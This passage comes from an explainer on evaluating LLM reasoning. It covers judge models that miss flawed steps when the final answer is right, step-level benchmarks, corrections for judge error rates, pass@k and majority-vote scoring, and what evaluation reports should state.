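| Missing premise (258) | deleted a fact from the question but not from the solution | the question no longer gives the omelette's eggs, yet the solution subtracts 4 |
| Shuffled reasoning (259) | put the steps in random order | "24 − 2 − 4 = 18. 4 × 6 = 24." |
| Missing reasoning (228) | removed an essential step | "4 × 6 = 24. So 18 are left." |
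| Circular reasoning (256) | had a model assert the answer in learned language | "18 are left, because 18 is the number that must remain." |

Nine models graded these solutions from 0 to 3, along with valid solutions and solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a flawless solution or below 3 for a flawed one. Separately, the models solved the original problems.

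Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, accepted at least 90.5% of the valid solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did far worse on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Claude Fable 5 did best, judging 83.4% of these solutions correctly, compared with about 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51.6% for GPT-5 and 25.2% for OpenAI's older o1.

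The 195 people who took the same kind of test scored 74.5% on the broken solutions and 80.8% when solving problems themselves. These scores aren't quite comparable with the models' because people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, where they did worse. People also rejected 17% of the valid solutions, while no model rejected more than 9.5%, and a grader who rejects more solutions will catch more of the broken ones. The average of accuracy on valid and on broken solutions is about 79% for people, at least 87% for Claude Fable 5 and between 71% and 74% for GPT-5. Comparing grading with solving within each group is more reliable, and only people graded nearly as well as they solved.

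The models identified most of the circular solutions but often missed shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly when a step was missing. People also did poorly on missing steps, scoring close to chance. A lenient teacher would probably accept some of the solutions with missing steps. One, for the same cycling problem, correctly found that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gave the answer, 25, without showing the subtraction of the last 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but excused it on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction "internally".

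Another solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to argue that a collection of 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, contains 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The solution includes a check that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles, but it doesn't derive the 20.

Still, graders were instructed to penalise logical leaps, and in one of the worked examples a solution with its steps in the wrong order scored 1 out of 3. A model that gave such a solution 3 wasn't applying the standard in its prompt, even if some teachers would be more lenient.

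### Whether a right answer sways the judge

Sun and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards accepting any solution with a right answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists part of this bias in LLM judges as "fallacy oversight", where a judge ignores errors in the steps and looks only at the result.

The high scores on solutions with wrong answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because those solutions contained different errors. Gemini 3 Flash had invented ordinary mistakes for them, such as bad arithmetic, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. The judges' written reasoning is more informative. They often solved the problem first, found that the answers matched, and then praised the flawed step or made up an excuse for it. However, Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that classified the judges' reasoning, agreed with human labels only about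 74% of the time.

The most direct test used four open-weight models, whose activations the researchers could change. They took flawed solutions that a model had wrongly accepted and made copies with the answer raised by one, for example from 18 to 19. While the model read the original solution, they replaced its activations at the answer with those from the altered copy. The text still contained 18, but the model processed it much as if it were 19. The replacement changed the verdict from valid to invalid in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, which was about the same effect as changing the answer in the text itself. Replacing the activations at a single layer changed 14% to 47% of verdicts.

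So the verdict depends heavily on the answer. But an unbiased judge that had overlooked the missing step would also change its verdict, because the solution now contains a new error (24 − 2 − 4 isn't 19). The result fits either a model that lets flaws pass when the answer is right or one that checks little besides the answer. Both are equally bad for finding false positives.

The models' activations give some support to the first explanation. The researchers trained a classifier to tell valid solutions from flawed ones, using cases where the model's verdict was correct. For GPT-oss-20B, it was about 89% accurate on new cases of the same kind. On flawed solutions that had fooled the model, the classifier's estimate that the solution was valid started near 50% and rose above 80% as the model wrote its evaluation. The model therefore seems to start undecided and gradually come to accept the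 solution. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the verdict was correct in every training case, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict the verdict.

Process reward models have a similar weakness, even though they rate individual steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, and 49% of those with a missing step. It also rejected about a fifth of the valid solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect the training labels are part of the cause. Developers often label a step by having a language model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. If a strong model continues from "4 × 6 = 22" and corrects the mistake, the wrong step gets a good label.

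Giving the judge the reference answer doesn't seem to help it find wrong steps. Ling and colleagues tested four small, inexpensive models on 600 solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The solutions came from PRMBench, a benchmark that inserts errors into correct solutions. Of 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference and the other showed a tiny one. GPT-5.4-nano judged about 70% of steps correctly without the answer and 68% with it. This makes sense if the models could already work out most of the answers. The result may not apply to questions the judge can't solve, or to judges given a full reference solution, which contains much more information than a final answer.

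### Scores on step-level benchmarks

The best-known test of finding errors in a chain is ProcessBench, which *NCV* (2025) describes as 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The judge has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The usual score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on valid ones:

2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on valid) ÷ (their sum)

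A judge that accepts every solution scores 0 on ProcessBench. On the benchmark's hardest part, Llama 3.3 70B judged 90.5% of the valid solutions correctly but only 28.2% of the flawed ones, which gave it a score of 43.0.

Later benchmarks use harder problems and stronger solvers. Pandit and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts analyse 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems and mark which errors were fatal and which were easy to repair. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools, such as web search, over many steps. The table's scores for the first four benchmarks run from 0 to 100 but aren't comparable across benchmarks. The *GPRM* in the table is a process reward model that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published in November 2026.

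| Benchmark | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | find the first wrong step | o1-mini 87.9; Qwen 72B reward model 78.3; GPRM 75.8 |
| PRMBench | rate every step | GPRM 74.6; o1-mini 68.8 |
| Hard2Verify | find the first wrong step | GPT-5 69.7; Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5; Qwen 72B reward model 37.3 |
| AdvancedMathBench | judge the proof and give sound reasons | DeepSeek-V4-Pro 65.1; GPT-5.5 64.9; Claude Opus 4.8 51.0 |
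| AgentProcessBench | find the first wrong step | GPT-5.2 58.3% correct |

The Qwen reward model scores less than half as high on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench, although the task is the same. According to Pandit and colleagues, weak judges do badly on Hard2Verify because they mark nearly every step as correct. Deciding whether a whole solution is valid is easier than locating the error, and GPT-5 scored 89.5 on this easier task.

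GPRM, a model with only 14 billion parameters, reads the rest of the chain before it rates a step. This helps with corrected slips such as "4 × 6 = 20, no, 24", where a scorer given only the first few symbols would mark the step wrong. In a comparison reported by Zhang and colleagues, adding the later steps cut the share of cases where the model flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

A judge's average score doesn't show whether it tends to accept invalid proofs or reject valid ones. On Kong and colleagues' proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid ones but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%. When GPT-5.5 also had to give a sound reason for rejecting a proof, its score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on a wrong or incomplete reason.

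Requiring a chain to pass several runs of a lenient judge makes the check stricter. Kong and colleagues trained a judge on expert annotations and accept a proof only if all eight runs accept it. If one run catches 60% of flawed chains and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones, eight independent runs would catch 99.9% of the flawed chains but also flag 34% of the valid ones.

Runs of the same model aren't independent, however, and they often repeat the same verdict. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, it did so unanimously 93.4% of the time. Critiques from a different model were more useful, ranking a correct proof above an incorrect one 85% to 90% of the time, where chance would be 50%. An evaluator who wants a second reading should probably get it from another model.

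### From stated steps to machine-checked proofs

Some systems make a solution easier to judge by first rewriting it as small steps, each with a stated justification. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with open models, running it three times on a set of 100 GPQA questions. The system answers only if LLM judges accept every step. It answered 35% of the time, and 87.6% of those answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first attempts.

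Checking every step used about as much output text per question as eight ordinary chains, so Gupta and colleagues also tried taking a vote over eight chains and answering only when enough of them agreed. The vote answered 35 questions and got 29 (82.9%) right. The difference of about 5 points between the two methods could easily be due to chance, so checking every step had no clear advantage over voting at picking right answers.

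The step-by-step argument might still be worth having in itself, but outside LLM auditors accepted only 61% to 68% of the arguments the system had certified. In 25 of 105 cases, the answer was right but the auditor rejected the argument. No human determined whether these rejections were correct, and some may be mistakes because the auditors saw a shortened version of each argument. Refusals are also hard to interpret. In a separate run of 100 problems with a smaller set-up, 52 ended because the rewriting failed before any judge had read a step.

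A proof assistant such as Lean replaces the judge with a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The proof has to be in a formal language. Unless the checker has a bug, an accepted proof contains no invalid step. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that writes formal proofs and uses the checker's feedback to try again. It proved 86.9% of the theorems in its test set with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% with GPT-6 Luna.

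A proof assistant only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means the same as the question. For the egg question, a proof assistant would accept a proof of "4 × 6 − 4 = 20", which is true but leaves out the cake. It would therefore certify the mistake in chains 5, 6 and 7.

Such mismatches also occur in published data. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) audited collections of formal statements and found defects in some statements that had been labelled correct. In one collection, 8 of the 12 statements that its method flagged had real defects. Numerical checks were especially reliable, and an LLM that compared the meanings had missed many of the defects they found. A numerical check could change the numbers in the egg question. If the cake took 5 eggs, the right answer would drop to 15, but the faulty statement would still give 20.

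Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid the translation problem by stating their puzzles in formal logic from the start. Few users ask questions in that form, and many questions in history or medicine have no useful formal version.

### Correcting a flaw rate for the judge's errors

For most benchmarks, then, an evaluator will have to use an imperfect judge. If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct the estimate of how often reasoning is flawed, but it can't be used to identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

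Suppose a judge reads 2,000 chains with right answers and flags 16% of them as flawed. It catches 60% of the flawed chains and wrongly flags 5% of the valid ones. If the true share of flawed chains is π, the judge should flag

0.60 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π)

of all chains. Setting this equal to 0.16 and solving for π gives

π = (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 20%

The judge's raw figure is too low here because the flawed chains it misses outnumber the valid ones it wrongly flags. Statisticians call the correction for this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form.

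The two error rates come from a sample that experts grade by hand. Say they read 200 other right-answer chains, chosen at random, and find 40 flawed and 160 valid. The judge had flagged 24 of the flawed chains (60%) and 8 of the valid ones (5%). With samples this small, the judge's real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, and its false-alarm rate from 3% to 10%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In the example, this interval runs from 12% to 28%. Having the judge read more chains would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-graded sample.

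The experts' grades alone give a better estimate here. The experts found flaws in 40 of 200 chains, also 20%, with an interval of about 15% to 26%. A judge this weak adds noise when the correction uses it by itself, but it can still help when combined with the experts' grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, which starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger share of chains in the full set than in the hand-graded sample. With the numbers above, it would give a margin of about 4.5 points either way, compared with 5.5 for the experts alone and 8 for the simple correction.

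The simple correction is more useful when the hand-graded chains come from a different set from the one being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate even if flawed chains are more common in one set, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. A developer could then measure the error rates once and use them for several models.

Lee and colleagues also recommend choosing how many flawed and valid chains to grade, instead of grading them in the proportion in which they occur. In the example, the best split of 200 would be about 72 flawed and 128 valid. That would narrow the margin only from 8 points to 7.5, and experts would have to read about 360 chains to find 72 flawed ones. Looking mainly among the chains the judge has flagged would be quicker, but it would make the catch rate look too high unless the analysis corrected for this.

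The correction becomes unstable when a judge flags flawed and valid chains at similar rates. The filter in *Beyond Correctness* removed 66% of the flawed right answers and 44% of the valid ones, so the formula divides by the difference, 0.22. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate would then move the estimate by more than four points. The formula can also give an impossible estimate, such as −4% if the judge in the example had flagged only 3% of the chains. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that found no problems in a batch of conversations, and concludes that the real rate can't be estimated without independent human checks.

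Error rates measured on one kind of material may not hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. In a hand-labelled sample, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the sample contained no pairs of that kind. The paper describes the assumption that the rates also hold for those pairs as plausible but untested.

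To estimate false positives, the hand-graded sample should contain only chains with right answers. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5 caught at least 97% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 52% of those with right answers. If the developer in the example had graded a mixture of both and measured a catch rate of 95%, the formula would have given (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or 12%, which leaves out two-fifths of the flawed chains.

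## Scoring and reporting a system that samples many times

Suppose an evaluator has graded both the answers and the reasoning of the ten egg chains. Four have the right answer, and two of those four have valid reasoning. The evaluator can use these counts to estimate how the system would do with fewer chains, such as two.

### Estimating scores from one pool

The usual method considers every group of k chains that one could pick from the n in the pool, and takes the share of groups that succeed. If c of the n chains have the right answer, then

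pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The fraction in the formula for pass@k is the share of groups that contain only wrong answers. For verified pass@k the formula is the same, but c counts only the chains with both the right answer and valid reasoning.

The ten egg chains form 45 pairs. Six pairs contain two right answers, 24 contain one and 15 contain none. In 28 pairs, neither chain reaches the right answer through valid reasoning.

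| Score | Pairs that succeed | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@2 | 30 of 45 | 67% | Is at least one of two chains right? |
| verified pass@2 | 17 of 45 | 38% | Is at least one of two chains right, with valid reasoning? |
| pass^2 | 6 of 45 | 13% | Are both chains right? |
| maj@2 | 18 of 45, with ties broken at random | 40% | Is the vote of two chains right? |

A simpler calculation treats the pool's shares as the model's true probabilities, as the earlier tables for the egg question did. It gives 1 − 0.6² = 64% for pass@2 and 0.4² = 16% for pass^2. This is fine for an illustration but biased as an estimate, because it can count the same chain twice. Averaged over many pools, its pass@k is too low and its pass^k is too high. The formulas above avoid this bias if the chains are independent, though they can still be far off for one small pool. For the egg question, they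 give a pass^5 of exactly zero because the pool has only four right chains, but the model could still get five right in a row.

For a benchmark, the evaluator should calculate the score for each question and then average the scores, because starting from the average accuracy gives the wrong result. If a model is right in every chain on half the questions and in none on the other half, its accuracy is 50% and its pass@2 is also 50%, because a second attempt never helps. Putting the average accuracy into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Bay and Yearick prove that this shortcut overstates coverage whenever some questions are harder for the model than others.

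The vote has no such short formula. An evaluator can instead pick many random groups of k chains, hold a vote in each and average the results, but needs a rule for ties. In 24 of the 45 egg pairs, one chain is right and the other is wrong. Breaking these ties at random gives 40%, the same as pass@1, because it amounts to picking one of the two chains at random. If every tie counted as right, maj@2 would be 67%, and if every tie counted as wrong, it would be 13%. Ties matter less in larger pools, but a reader still needs to know the rule. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) scores a tie as the chance that a random pick among the tied answers is right, which favours neither the right answer nor the wrong ones.

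*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact average of the vote over all possible groups. It was usually faster than sampling 2,000 random groups. For the egg pool, the exact value of maj@3 is 45.6%.

The algorithm requires the number of chains that gave each answer, but many published logs record only whether each chain was right. Gui and colleagues show that when nine chains are drawn from a pool of 20 with eight right, their vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong chains all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, right-or-wrong labels left the accuracy of a nine-chain vote uncertain by 16 to 33 points, depending on the model, which is about as large as the differences between the four models. Adding the number of unreadable answers and the number of answer options narrowed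 the uncertainty to between 8 and 14 points, and the full answer counts removed it. Gui and colleagues therefore ask developers to release the counts.

A log of labels is enough to compute a stricter score, which counts a question as solved only if more than half the chains are right. The egg pool fails this test because only four of its ten chains are right, but its vote still returns the correct answer, 18. Across 104 combinations of model and task, the vote's accuracy was a median of 5.8 points higher than the stricter score.

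### Matching the score to the use

The egg pool can score anywhere from 13% to 100%, depending on the measure. The right measure to report is the one that counts what matters to the person relying on the output.

| Use | What to score | Egg pool |
|---|---|---|
| A product returns one voted answer | whether that answer is right | right |
| A tutor shows an explanation with the answer | whether the answer is right and the explanation valid | 50%, if it shows a random winning chain |
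| A user samples once | pass@1 | 40% |
| A programmer can recognise a right answer and samples twice | pass@2 | 67% |
| An automated process needs two right answers in a row | pass^2 | 13% |
| A tester looks for harmful output | whether any chain is harmful | none is |

Reporting coverage for a product that chooses its answer by vote can badly mislead buyers. On MATH-500, the small Llama model's coverage was nearly twice its accuracy with voting.

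For the tutor, the evaluator has to grade the text that students see, which may be the chain a reward model scored highest or a new explanation the tutor writes after the vote. In either case, the share of valid chains in the pool isn't the relevant figure.

Voting is a particularly bad way to summarise a safety test because it discards rare answers. Suppose one chain in a pool of 1,000 contains instructions for making a poison. The vote won't return it, but a random group of 100 chains from the pool has a 10% chance of including it. At that rate, if a million people each sampled the model once, about 1,000 would get such instructions. Finding no harmful chain among 1,000 doesn't rule the problem out, because a model that produces harmful chains 0.3% of the time would still pass that test about one time in 20.

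A discarded chain is harmless if it is only text that the software deletes unread. But an agent that can send emails or delete files may do damage during an attempt that later loses the vote, so a tester should count every attempt.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) applies a similar principle to systems with several components and measures a language model according to its role. In its example, GPT-4 plans how to rearrange blocks, and a second use of GPT-4 accepts or rejects the plans. The planner's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, a reliability of 0.40. The paper measures the evaluator by how often it accepts bad plans and how often it rejects good ones. Estimating these rates requires recording the model's output before any other component acts on it. For a system that votes, this means saving every chain before the selection rule runs.

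### Are discarded chains a defect?

One could object that wrong chains are an ordinary part of search. A chess program evaluates thousands of losing moves before it plays a good one, and nobody counts those as mistakes. Likewise, if the vote returns 18, the six chains that reached a different answer may not seem to matter.

This argument is good when a reliable check chooses the result. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and a proof assistant accepts one, the 999 failures don't make the theorem any less certain, as long as the formal statement is the intended one. Bay and Yearick note that further sampling keeps helping when there is such a check.

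But a majority vote counts answers without checking them. The chess program drops a move because it has found a strong reply to it, while the vote drops 20 because only three chains gave that answer and four gave 18. The wrong chains also count as votes for rival answers, so two more that left out the cake would have made the egg system return 20. The wrong chains shouldn't lower the score for the returned answer, but they are evidence of how likely the system is to return it again.

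The argument doesn't apply to chains 3 and 4, because they gave the winning answer and the system didn't discard them. The search also costs money, so even a developer with a perfect checker should report how many attempts the system made.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark on November 24, 2026 that uses a version of pass^k as its main score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do, but not how often it fails at easy ones. Their exam has 544 elementary questions about text and images. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

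The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. A model has to give 16 correct answers to pass a family, four to each question, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The exam samples six answers per question. Suppose a model gets five of six right on one question and all six right on the other three. The formula for pass^4 gives that one question a score of C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) = 5 ÷ 15, or one third. If the exam uses this formula, the model loses two-thirds of the credit for the family because of one wrong answer out of 24.

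The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Their family scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7% on families, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Astra's errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, 16 in a row would be right only about 70% of the time, but Astra got all 16 right 92.4% of the time. A user would find it completely dependable on most of these tasks and quite unreliable on a few.

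The family score doesn't describe a product that votes, since voting removes many occasional errors and makes others more consistent. To measure such a product's reliability, an evaluator would have to run the whole voting procedure several times on each question and apply pass^k to the answers it returns.

These scores also don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' scores. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the results are less informative about a product that handles only text.

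### How much extra samples add to a benchmark estimate

Humanity's First Exam collects 3,264 answers from each model, but these carry much less information than answers to 3,264 unrelated questions would. If a model gets a question right once, the question is probably easy for that model, which will probably get it right again. The second answer therefore adds little to an estimate of the model's average accuracy.

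Bay and Yearick measure this with r, the correlation between attempts at the same question. An r of 0 means that the model has the same chance of success on every question, and an r of 1 means that it always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. With n attempts per question, each question contributes as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

single attempts at different questions would. They call this the effective number of samples. As n grows, it approaches a limit of 1 ÷ r. In sampling logs from two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH, r was between 0.41 and 0.61.

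| Attempts per question | Effective number, r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Suppose a model is right in 70% of its chains, and r is 0.5. Sampling one chain on each of 100 questions gives a margin of error of about 9 points. Sampling ten chains on each question reduces it to 6.7 points, while sampling one chain on each of 1,000 questions reduces it to 2.8. An evaluator who sampled ten chains on each of 100 questions but treated all 1,000 chains as independent would also report 2.8 points, less than half the real margin.

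Differences in difficulty between questions alone can produce a correlation of this size. If a model is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the rest, r is about 0.43, even if the chains for each question are independent. An evaluator can estimate r from any log that gives the number of right chains for each question.

Bay and Yearick recommend about 1 ÷ r attempts per question, or around two, and using the rest of the budget for more questions. This is sensible for estimating how well a model does on a kind of question, but less useful for measuring how it does on one fixed set, such as the 30 problems of a particular contest. With the same 70% accuracy and r of 0.5, a single run on 30 problems would typically land about 6 points from the model's long-run average on those problems. Averaging 16 runs cuts this to 1.5 points. But the 30 problems may be easier or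 harder for the model than others of their kind, which adds a typical error of about 6 points to any estimate for that kind of problem, and more runs cannot reduce it.

The measured values of r come from 2024 models. The frontier models that gave the same answer five times out of five to nearly every LSAT question would have an r close to 1, so extra attempts would add even less. The formula also applies only to average single-chain accuracy. Two chains per question may be enough to estimate pass@1, but a developer who wants to know how well a vote over 40 chains does needs at least 40 chains per question.

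When questions come in families, a score's confidence interval should treat each family as one unit. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families. With 136 families, a score near 86% could have a margin of up to 6 points, so small gaps between the top models shouldn't be taken too seriously.

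### Showing users a split vote

A product that chooses answers by vote can show users only the winning answer or show how the votes divided. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often users would see disagreement even when nothing is wrong. They assume that advisers answer a two-option question independently, each with the same chance of being correct. An adviser can be a separate AI model or another sample from the same one. They count a panel of advisers as split if each option gets at least two votes.

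If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but they are split about 88% of the time. A user who treats any disagreement as a sign of failure would distrust most of these answers for no good reason.

If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. That threshold is 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and 6 at 60%. A panel can be both split and correct, so this isn't a reason to stop adding advisers. Sasahara and colleagues suggest the threshold only as a guide to which panel sizes to use when testing different displays.

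The size of the lead does carry information. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. The odds that the majority is right are

(p ÷ (1 − p))^d

where p is each adviser's accuracy and d is the lead in votes. Here that is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Trusting a close vote less is therefore reasonable.

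However, a developer shouldn't calculate the confidence shown to users this way, because the formula needs the model's accuracy on the particular question, and a benchmark gives only an average. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of two-option questions and 10% of the time on the rest, so its average accuracy is 70%. The table compares it with a model that is right 70% of the time on every question.

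| Vote of 14 chains | Right, if every question is at 70% | Right, if questions are at 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8–6 | 84.5% | 74% |
| 14–0 | over 99.999% | 75% |

On the mixed questions, a unanimous vote is hardly more trustworthy than a close one, because the model is just as consistent when it is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues also warn against applying an average to individual questions, and note that a split vote looks the same whether the model leans towards the right answer or the wrong one. Displayed confidence should therefore be based on measured results on similar questions.

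One purely theoretical paper proposes comparing three displays: the separate answers; the same answers with the winner's lead and an estimated confidence; and one combined answer with a confidence and a link to the rest. It doesn't show which of these helps users most. It also proposes keeping a minority answer visible if it points to a serious risk. For example, if two of ten responses warn that two medicines are dangerous together, the user should see the warning even though it lost the vote.

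For the egg question, a user who saw "18 (4 of 10 responses)" would know that the answer is shaky, but not what to do about it. If the display added "three responses gave 20 because they left out the cake", the user could reread the question to work out which answer is right. A language model would probably write this summary and could misdescribe the chains, so a developer would need to check it. The display should also avoid implying that all four responses that gave 18 reasoned correctly.

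### How Google labels its scores

Published scores are easier to compare when developers say whether they used majority voting. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) states that all Gemini scores are pass@1 unless otherwise noted, and that a single attempt allows "no majority voting or parallel test-time compute". Google used default sampling settings and averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. Averaging makes the score steadier without raising its expected value, because it reports the mean of several single attempts instead of selecting one answer from them.

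Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think likewise gives pass@1 scores unless otherwise specified. The term can be ambiguous because a product may sample several chains within what a user sees as one attempt, in which case pass@1 would measure the accuracy of the selected answer. The Flash-Lite document avoids this ambiguity by explicitly excluding voting and parallel compute.

Some comparisons still mix methods. In the Deep Think document, scores for other companies' models are self-reported unless Google states otherwise. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, Google used results from the highest reasoning setting where available and the best available results elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to fill a table, but a reader has to look up each company's sampling method separately.

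When models have similar scores, small differences in method could decide their ranking. In the results table on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page, the row for SWE-Bench Verified is marked "Single attempt", and four of its five scores are between 79.6% and 80.8%. If one company had chosen the best of several attempts while the others made only one, its model could easily have come first.

The same table shows a good way to report selected scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, one row lists scores in a common harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) and another lists scores in the best harness each company reported. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in the common harness and 77.3% in its own. A developer could likewise report a single-chain score next to a voted score, so readers can see how much comes from the model and how much from the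 system around it.

### What a report should state

For the egg question, a complete report would fit in a short table.

| Item | Egg question |
|---|---|
| Samples | 10 chains, with the model version, prompt, temperature and length limit |
| Selection rule | majority vote |
| Extraction rule | last number in the text, without units; a response with no number casts no vote |
| Tie rule | random choice among the tied answers |
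| Cost | all text from the ten chains, and from any scorer or judge |
| Selected score beside pass@1 | vote right; 40% of chains right |
| Vote shares | 18: 4; 20: 3; 22: 2; 16: 1 |
| Valid reasoning | 2 of the 4 chains with the right answer, with the grading rules |

The extraction rule also covers how to count unreadable responses, which can matter more than the choice of model. On one collection of older reasoning tasks, 22.6% of responses had no usable answer. Gui and colleagues found that counting these as votes for one shared wrong answer, instead of leaving them out of the vote, changed accuracy by up to 49 points. On SuperGPQA and GPQA, where such responses were rare, the difference was at most 0.3 points.

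A report should count the compute used by every chain, including those whose answers weren't chosen. In one set of SuperGPQA results, going from nine votes to 17 nearly doubled the sampling but raised accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.56 points. Developers who see only the 17-vote score can't decide whether the extra sampling is worthwhile for them.

*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) reports several different scores from one project. Single runs averaged 70.67%, with a range of 68.9% to 72.3%. A vote over 16 runs scored 74.6%. Adding more samples on questions with close votes, up to 512, raised this to 77.3%, and adding an equal number from a Qwen3 thinking model raised it to 79.4%. Reporting 79.4% as the main result would be accurate, but a user who runs the model once should expect about 71%.

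In the same project, single runs had similar scores, but two runs gave different answers to 214 questions on average. The project drew 16 more samples for each of the 201 questions where the winning answer led by six votes or fewer. The winner changed on 33 of them, and on 29 of those the lead had been two votes or fewer. Reporting the lead on each question therefore helps readers see which answers would probably change in another run.

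If space is short, a report can give the share of questions with a unanimous vote and the accuracy on those questions, as *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* does. The two figures belong together because a system can be very accurate when its votes are unanimous but rarely produce a unanimous vote.

To measure how often the reasoning is valid, an evaluator needs an audit by experts or by a judge whose error rates have been measured and corrected for. The audit should sample the chains that the system shows its users, not the whole pool. Suppose the vote is right on 90% of questions, and experts find valid reasoning in 80 of 100 randomly chosen displayed chains with right answers. The system then gives a right answer with a valid explanation on about 72% of questions. With only 100 chains audited, the true figure could be anywhere from about 64% to 78%.
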